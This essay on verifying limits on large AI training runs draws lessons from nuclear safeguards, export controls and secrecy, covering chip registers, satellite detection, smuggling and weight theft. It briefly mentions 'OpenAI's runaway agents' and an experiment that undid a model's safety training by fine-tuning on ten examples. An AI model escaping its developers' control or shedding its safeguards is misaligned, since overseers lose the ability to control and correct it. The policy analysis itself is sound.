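A limit is too low if most of the projects it catches turn out to be harmless and inspectors can't keep up with them. The first model trained with more than 10^26 operations appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far too many for an agency that can closely examine only five. A limit is too high if models below it reach the capability it was meant to catch, if serious incidents involve exempt models, or if developers start finishing their training runs just short of it. A fixed compute threshold can be too low and too high at the same time. Moving it would then ease one problem but worsen the other, so officials would need a second test, such as measured capability, to distinguish between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

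## Finding undeclared projects

A developer that plans to cross an agreed limit can declare its project and accept inspection, or keep the project secret. Officials can't test a project or review its safety case if they don't know it exists. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. For their first few decades they mostly checked the sites that governments told them about, and in 1991 they learned how much they had missed.

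### The safeguards procedure

The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state, chooses suitable measures, carries them out and draws a conclusion. The state must first make a declaration. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that states must report every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, mills and some waste sites, and must require operators to keep accounts.

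Even a false declaration can help inspectors, because a liar has to keep many details consistent. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and told the IAEA that hospitals needed it for radiation shielding, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency noted the mismatch in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

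The accounts work much like a shop's stocktaking. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Suppose an area starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and sends out 60. It should hold 190, so if inspectors measure 188, two kilograms are unaccounted for. A small difference may only be measurement error. But in a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

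Inspectors check the accounts on site by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. A state could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors measure many containers quickly and a random sample of them carefully. If a state has tampered with one container in twenty, a random sample of 45 has a 90 per cent chance of including at least one tampered container, because 1 − 0.95^45 is about 0.90. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

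How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into a bomb. Training slides from the IAEA give intervals of one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that are ready to use, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and twelve months for material that needs further enrichment or time in a reactor. Critics think these intervals are out of date because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than plants did when the agency chose the intervals.

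Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras to maintain what it calls "continuity of knowledge". If nobody has opened a sealed container, inspectors can trust their last measurement of its contents. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which a laboratory checks for particles of nuclear material. If a plant has secretly enriched uranium to a higher level, particles of that uranium will usually remain. Satellite images help inspectors check that buildings match the plans the state has submitted.

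The cycle ends with a finding on each state, some stronger than others. For 2024, after more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) again puts the number of states with the stronger finding at 75 for 2025. Even with its long experience, the IAEA can rule out secret nuclear work in fewer than half of the states it inspects.

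### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and admitted inspectors to its declared sites every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams with far wider powers uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the annual inspections had missed almost all of it. Some of the hidden installations were at Tuwaitha, a research centre where inspectors regularly visited other buildings.

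The inspectors had followed their rules. As the IAEA explains, routine inspections under the standard agreement cover only the points in a declared site where nuclear material is expected to pass. The agency could ask for a special inspection if it considered a state's information inadequate, but it knew little about Iraq beyond what Iraq had told it.

North Korea exposed a related weakness a year later. It had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor and hidden the work whenever inspectors were present, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research group in Washington (NTI, 2021). Laboratory analysis of samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council. The agency had to show only that it could not verify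 North Korea's account, not that a bomb programme existed.

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a broad reform that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that states may choose to sign. States that sign must also report their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and fuel-related research, even if the research uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection, and can take samples at other locations. By June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force.

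The protocol lets inspectors visit a suspicious site, but they first have to know where it is. Baker finds that they depend mainly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies for this, and that the IAEA has no comparably reliable method of its own. In 2014, inspectors made only 78 visits under the protocol, compared with more than 2,700 ordinary inspections and design checks, according to IAEA (2015). An AI inspectorate would also depend on such tips, which would be awkward because the United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI computing, also have two of the largest intelligence services. Each would gladly report on the other's companies but be reluctant to report on its own.

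Inspectors can also lose access they once had. In June 2026, ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) described a confidential report in which the agency said it could not inspect the Iranian sites affected by the June 2025 war. The agency could no longer verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had previously declared.

### A company's secret and a government's secret

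Panda and McKeon distinguish checking civilian work inside a state from checking an arms agreement between states, and different tools are available for each. A government that suspects a company on its own territory can demand billing records, question employees and obtain a search warrant. If Washington suspects Beijing of breaking an agreement to cap training runs, it has only the access it negotiated and what its satellites and spies can find.

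Under the American and Soviet missile treaties, inspectors visited declared sites, and each side looked for secret ones by its own means. Panda and McKeon point out that, by contrast, a state breaks its obligations to the IAEA merely by refusing safeguards. For AI, the worst case is a secret project run by a government, because the police and regulators who would normally uncover it work for that government.

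### Looking for an AI project

Parts of the nuclear procedure carry over easily to AI. Developers can declare their data centres and training runs, and inspectors can count chips, lock cabinets and install cameras. But AI has nothing like environmental sampling. A data centre looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a legal one, so inspectors need records from the time of the run. For now those records come from the developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them.

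A chip register is the closest equivalent to material accounting. It would identify every advanced chip and track it from the factory to the scrapyard. Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they can be counted individually and don't collect in a processing plant's pipes. No worldwide register exists, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates one as feasible in the near term, partly because so few factories make advanced chips.

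The register would be incomplete from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect about a million to remain without a known owner after further work. That is 5 per cent of the total, enough to fill a hundred facilities with 10,000 chips each. The register would also miss chips that smugglers diverted later, and it would not show how the registered chips were being used.

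Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. They base this on one test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But better cameras would not help much, because smaller data centres have the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets.

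How much this matters depends on what a facility of a given size can train. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its top speed, the times are roughly these:

| Facility size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible to satellites? | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually | 1 month | 10 months |
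| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 8 years | 80 years |

Today, satellites can help enforce a limit of 10^26 operations, because a facility too small to spot would need years to reach it. But if Ho is right that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, a year from now a data centre that looks like a supermarket could match today's 10^26-operation models after ten months of training.

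Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can quickly spot a data centre's large, steady load, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads. The records also don't show whether a data centre is running a climate simulation or training an AI model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Like satellite images, electricity records can give inspectors a reason to visit a site, but they still have to go inside to check what it is being used for.

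Cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, have better records. For billing, they already record which chips a customer used, for how long and how they were connected. They can also run software that recognises training from its pattern of power and network use. It was 95 per cent accurate on ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to fool it. Each provider knows only about its own customers, and cloud records don't cover companies or ministries that own their hardware.

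With hardware attestation, the chip itself would provide a cryptographically signed statement of where it is or what it has run. Location is the easier of the two to check. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million over several years.

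Attesting to the work itself is much harder, because a frontier training run uses thousands of chips together and the H100 can attest only to what a single chip runs. A reliable meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, so work begun now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2 × 10^23 by 2032, which a hundred H100s could perform in ten weeks. By the time the meters are in wide use, the runs they were designed to count might no longer need a large data centre.

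*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record short, timestamped digital fingerprints of all the data entering and leaving a data centre through its cables. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. Neither side would need to trust the other's chips. The paper covers only clusters that inspectors already know about and expressly excludes undeclared ones.

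Auditors inside companies can see code, test results and plans for the next model, which outside sensors can't detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditing can begin as soon as a company allows it, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Outsiders waited two months to hear about OpenAI's runaway agents, and a resident auditor might have told them sooner. But a company that hides a project in a separate building won't give auditors access to it.

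Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests a programme modelled on the American financial regulator's, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it can't protect an engineer in a secret laboratory abroad.

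Whistleblowers are most useful for finding large projects, which are also the easiest to find by satellite. If each member of a project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 staff has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed within the year, and one with ten staff has a 10 per cent chance. Whistleblowers can be mistaken or angry with their employer, so a tip needs an inspection to confirm it.

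### Research leaves a smaller trace

Training runs are easier to detect than AI research, so a government that also wanted to restrict research would have to look for much smaller computing clusters. Scher reports that about half of the new methods used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and eight chips fit in one server. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

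Scher lists 28 methods that might still help, including interviews with researchers, AI reviews of a company's code, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Several are practical only because there are probably just tens of thousands of relevant researchers worldwide. Officials would also have many opportunities to abuse these methods, and Scher warns that governments could use some of them for political repression.

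One way to find small secret projects is to monitor the large clusters they eventually need. An idea that works on eight chips often fails on thousands, so a secret group needs a large cluster to test it and later to train a model with it. If inspectors already monitor the large clusters, they can review the code that runs there and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. A group with its own large cluster could avoid this check, which is one reason Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

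Automating research makes undeclared projects harder to find. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and no one is left to blow the whistle. Scher thinks automation would also help slightly, because fewer people would object to intrusive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

An agreement could give inspectors the right to search anywhere, but governments might never ask them to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, and the state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever requested such an inspection.

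### The case for preparing early

Baker is more hopeful. He examined three families of nuclear agreement (non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian arms limits and test bans) and found no known major failure of the strongest inspection system in each. Those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. Weaker systems, like the one in Iraq, had failed and then improved. He concludes that inspectors could manage the foreseeable problems of verifying limits on large-scale AI training if governments prepared in two ways.

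To prepare, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without revealing the owner's data or software. Governments would also set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later. Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

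Cost is unlikely to be a major obstacle to inspecting data centres. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost at a level similar to or lower than the about $150 million that the IAEA spent on verification in 2022. Companies are investing more than $400 billion in the buildings, so inspections would add very little to the total.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would not include violations that nobody detected. Baker also limits his case to training on thousands of specialised chips, and assumes that nobody can get round the rules by using ordinary ones. Within those limits, the later research mostly supports him. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could keep track of new chips and monitor known data centres even if the compute limit had to fall a long way, but they expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first.

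They add that if governments could track every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. This strengthens Baker's argument for starting early, since every year without a register adds chips that inspectors will later have to find. But much of the technical work he called for in 2023 remains undone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and found that physical inspection, the oldest, was ready, but that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

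### Three inspections or seven

Governments may refuse inspections even when the inspections would work. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

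Both numbers were political judgements, and neither came from seismologists. Governments weighed how much doubt they could accept against how much spying they would tolerate. If there had been 50 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors had picked among them at random, they would have had a 6 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with three inspections and a 14 per cent chance with seven.

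Daley argues that access which reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each would need records of how the other had used its chips, and those records might also reveal how the other makes its best models. Limiting the records protects the secrets but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better analysis does not solve this, because a tool that finds more evidence of cheating in the records also finds more secrets.

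The nuclear powers revealed a surprising amount to each other, including where their missile bases were. Under one treaty, each let 30 foreign monitors live beside a missile factory. AI secrets may be harder to protect during an inspection. A monitor can measure a missile without learning how to build one, but a new training method may be an idea short enough for an inspector to remember. Methods that show inspectors only digital fingerprints of the data are meant to address this problem, and developing them is probably the most valuable technical work now under way on verification.

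Remote sensing eventually eased the problem for nuclear tests. A network of about 300 stations now monitors the world for nuclear explosions, although the comprehensive test ban it was built to verify has not come into force. For AI, remote methods are likely to get worse because the facilities they need to detect are shrinking. Daley also assumes that both sides want warning of what the other is doing, but a government that expects a lasting advantage from being first has no reason to warn the other.

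### How long inspectors have

Suppose a monthly check has a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret project. The project escapes one check with probability 0.8 and n independent checks with probability 0.8^n, so the chance that inspectors have found it after n months is

1 − 0.8^n.

The chance that inspectors will have detected a project rises from about half after three months to 74 per cent after six months and 98 per cent after 18 months. Detection therefore depends on how long a project takes as well as on how good the check is. A state building its first enrichment plant usually needs years, but a training run takes weeks or months, so inspectors have a much better chance of catching an AI project if they start looking while the developer is still collecting chips and building the data centre.

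They also have to find the project early enough for someone to act. If governments need two months to respond, only the first four checks on a six-month project are useful, and the chance of catching it in time falls from 74 to 59 per cent.

It is optimistic to assume that the checks are independent. Suppose that each check has a 40 per cent chance of detecting any given project in one half of all secret projects, and no chance of detecting those in the other half. The first check would still find 20 per cent of the projects on average. But after six months inspectors would have found only 48 per cent, and they would never find more than half. Something similar happened in Iraq, where repeated inspections of declared sites did little to reveal undeclared ones.

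Adding a different kind of check helps more than repeating the same one. If whistleblowers add an independent 10 per cent chance of detection each month to the original 20 per cent, the chance of finding the project within six months rises from 74 to 86 per cent. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each monthly check wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent facilities, such a facility has a 60 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in 18 months.

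If inspectors detect no secret projects, either there are none or the inspectors can't find them. Two signs would point to the second explanation. One is a growing gap between the number of chips that factories have made and the number that inspectors can locate. The other is a model with abilities that declared computing and known methods can't account for. Scher proposes testing for this second sign, but it appears only after a secret project has succeeded.

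Using fewer chips makes a project harder to see but also slower. With a tenth as many chips, a one-month project takes about ten months, so inspectors get ten monthly checks instead of one. Suppose the single check has a 20 per cent chance of finding the faster project. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of finding the slower one, inspectors will find it 40 per cent of the time. If the chance per check is only 1 per cent, they will find it less than 10 per cent of the time.

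## Restricting chips, trained models and know-how

Inspectors will miss some secret projects. But a government can hold back even a builder it doesn't know about if it controls an excludable input, which is something the builder needs and can't get from anyone else. An AI builder needs chips and either a trained model to start from or the know-how to train one.

### How suppliers guard bomb material

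India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They keep two export control lists. One covers goods made for nuclear work, such as reactors and centrifuges. The other covers goods that also have non-nuclear uses, such as special steels and precision machine tools. The group added this second list in 1992, after inspectors learned how Iraq had bought equipment for its nuclear weapons programme.

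A company must get a licence from its own government to export a listed item. Officials check who the buyer is and how it plans to use the item. For nuclear goods, the buyer's government must promise peaceful use, accept IAEA safeguards, protect the item from theft and ask permission before passing it on. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, so that the buyer can't simply go to another member. Each member enforces its own laws under the arrangement, which is not a treaty, and a factory in a country outside the group need not follow the rules.

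Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found most of the gaps in export controls. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and, just as usefully, the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan bought the parts separately, and many were not yet on any control list. A British company supplied inverters, which regulate a centrifuge's speed, to fill an order supposedly placed for a textile mill.

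From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges. A Malaysian factory made some of the parts, and trading companies in Dubai hid their destination. In October 2003, the United States and its allies diverted a ship bound for Libya and found centrifuge parts in its containers. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

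Export controls failed to stop Khan for more than fifteen years, but they made the work slow and expensive. Pakistan needed about a decade to get from stolen designs to a bomb, and Libya never got its enrichment plant running. American officials took Libya's equipment away and stored it in Tennessee, but they could not remove the network's information in the same way. Some of its suppliers had electronic copies of bomb designs, and although the Swiss government destroyed the copies it seized, nobody can be sure there were no others.

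### Advanced chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments might control chips roughly as they control enriched uranium. Developers must own or rent the chips they use, and an owner can disconnect an unwelcome user. Two developers can't use the same processing power at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because, once published, they cost almost nothing to copy. The supply of chips is also highly concentrated. Nvidia dominates their design, and TSMC and ASML dominate their manufacture. A newcomer could not replace any of these companies quickly, since ASML's machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

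*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, goes further and proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and the model's scores on standard tests. It also compares compute to the fissile material in a bomb, since more of either generally gives a bigger result. The correlation is good evidence that large training runs produce better models than small ones, but it does not show how much compute a given ability will take next year, which a supplier would need to know.

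Sastry and colleagues make the comparison more carefully. They accept that nuclear technology has no parallel to releasing a model's weights, and that chip controls do little to restrict who uses a model after that. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because a smuggled chip will fail or become outdated within several years, while stolen uranium-235 stays usable more or less indefinitely.

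The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI computing power. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations had reported missing from legitimate channels, then adjusted the total by assuming that about a quarter of cases are detected. Second, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close given how much guesswork both involved. The reported cases range from a student with six chips to employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors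 accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth.

The smuggled chips were only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but a leak of that size can matter more than it would with most contraband. By comparison, 3 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium would make more than a thousand bombs. Running together at 40 per cent of top speed, 660,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in under five days. Such a run is unlikely because the smuggled chips are divided among many owners, but a builder that could wait a few months would need only a small fraction of them.

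Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about intermediaries in third countries and about Chinese developers who use American chips remotely (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

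McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that the senators never learned how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies, the number they most needed. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In October 2023 the US government barred chip sales to any company headquartered in China. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean company, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies went on supplying it.

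Investigators have yet to establish what Nvidia knew. The chip rule was weak because it depended on the buyer's address, which a buyer can quickly change. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, require a licence for a centrifuge whoever is buying it. On 16 November 2026 the American government began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also stopped Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they were forbidden to buy. Renting had mostly been legal until then, so Chinese developers who could afford it did not need smuggled chips.

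China's chip production does not yet seriously weaken the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. If it used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

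Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, found the same gap when they estimated the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the site's roofs, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and combined the answer with Huawei's chip sales. Their estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

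For a government in a race with China, that is an excellent result. It is much less reassuring if the goal is to stop anyone from building a particular dangerous model, because the smaller site may be big enough to train it, however much larger the other site is. If Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, the Inner Mongolian site could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

Falling compute requirements shorten whatever delay a restriction buys. Suppose a restriction cuts a builder's compute to 1/k of what it would have had, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The builder then has to wait an extra

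ln k / ln r

years, assuming that it hears about the improvements and that compute was what held it back. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, together with an end to licensed sales, would widen the American lead in compute from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. If this means that Chinese developers have half as much compute as before, it delays them by about four months when r is 10, Anson Ho's best guess, and by about eight months when r is 3.

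The best Chinese open-weight model trails the public frontier by only about three months. The best American open-weight model, whose maker faces no export controls, trails it by about six. Chip controls may well have slowed the Chinese laboratories, but they have not produced a gap in model capabilities anywhere near three years.

Kahn and Horowitz conclude in AI Frontiers that access to chips cannot be restricted well enough for a non-proliferation regime. They expect Chinese companies to reproduce the supply chain eventually, partly because export controls give them a reason to. Better algorithms can also substitute for hardware, and the approach that depends on enormous amounts of compute may stop producing much progress. They think controls can gain time, and that the important decision is how to use it.

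They are right about the window but overstate the contrast with uranium. Many countries have uranium ore, and Pakistan and North Korea both learned to enrich it despite suppliers' efforts to stop them. Nuclear controls also delayed builders, and the delays were long because the amount of uranium a bomb needs hardly changes from one decade to the next, whereas an AI builder shut out today needs fewer chips every month.

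Suppliers must also be willing to withhold the goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if American companies sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter club, whose members would sell chips and chipmaking machines only to one another and could stop outsiders from renting chips. It also discusses ending AI chip production altogether, which would leave smugglers with much less to divert but deprive everyone of the chips' harmless uses.

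### Trained models

A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, so the developer may not notice the theft, whereas a stolen nuclear weapon is missing from its owner's stockpile. Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of a trained model as medium. That rating makes most sense as an average of two very different cases, because a developer can cut off any customer while it keeps the weights on its own machines but can't cut off anyone once it publishes them.

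After releasing an open model, the developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it has no list of the people who have already downloaded the file and can't delete their copies. If testers later find a dangerous ability, the developer can release a corrected version, but owners of the original can ignore it. With a closed model, the developer can change the version everyone uses that same day.

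Some developers have therefore released models in stages. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version until November to see whether people misused the smaller ones. By August, two graduates of Brown University had built their own version using about $50,000 worth of computing. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Staging works only if nobody can reproduce the model in the meantime and every recipient keeps the weights private.

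Thieves can steal a model's weights by hacking or with an insider's help. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits the data leaving its most sensitive machines to a hundredth of that rate, the theft takes about nine days, and someone may notice it in that time. Anthropic adopted controls of this kind in 2025. They offer much less protection against an employee who has permission to move the file.

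A follower can distil a closed model without copying its weights, by asking it many questions and training on the answers. Kembery describes an early example, Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from textbook exercises written by GPT-3.5. They matched or beat some models with about twice as many weights. A developer can block accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but it can't hide the answers from paying customers. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American laboratories tried in November 2026 to close this route to Chinese companies, along with smuggling and renting.

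A developer can give defenders time to prepare by restricting access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, allowing selected organisations to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Defenders had about two months before Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

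Defenders had longer before anyone could download such a model without safeguards. Downloadable models usually trail the best models by six to seven months on hacking. An equivalent would arrive in late 2026 if that lag is counted from Mythos Preview, or in the middle of 2027 if it is counted from when ordinary progress would have reached the same level. Either way, the restriction was worth having only if defenders used the time to fix security flaws.

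### Whether to restrict open weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open-weight models could make AI less safe. Most countries have too few chips to train their own model. Only 39 host a public cloud region, a cluster of data centres whose capacity anyone can rent, and only 30 of those offer the specialised processors that AI needs. A government or university elsewhere can either download and adapt a model or depend on a foreign company. If rich countries block downloads, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where there is no oversight.

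Gomes also doubts that restriction deals with the worst weakness. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to undo a closed model's safety training with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not protect a model if its developer lets customers retrain it.

The evidence that users would move elsewhere is mostly indirect. Gomes cites chip smuggling, including a network that moved $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden chatbots. But office workers breaking company policy are weak evidence of what a terrorist would do. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and refuse the job, which nobody can do for a model on a private computer.

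The argument is much stronger against restriction by one country alone. At least four Chinese companies release models close to the frontier, so an American ban would mainly change whose models people download. Restriction could work if every developer near the frontier accepted it, and there are few enough of them to negotiate with. Gomes would rather leave the weights open and have the chips check what they run. But reliable on-chip meters are years from widespread use, and many downloaded models already run on ordinary computers that would not have these meters.

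### Know-how

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish their measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, because those neutrons could keep a chain reaction going. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within weeks German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

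Szilard had more success in 1940, when Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians still argue about how much difference the secrecy made.

Katja Grace, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes that Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best. It probably helped bring about the more formal censorship that followed, and it made physicists think about what their work could do. Secrecy could also alert other countries to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

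The Manhattan Project had guards and censors and told most workers only what their own job required, but Soviet spies still got in. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Spying could not save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium.

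Toby Ord draws on this record when he warns that AI developers can't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work. Secrecy may give them even less time than it gave nuclear weapons builders. The Soviet Union had the plans four years before it had a bomb, but a rival that already owns enough chips can try a stolen training method the same week. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that rivals need to cooperate.

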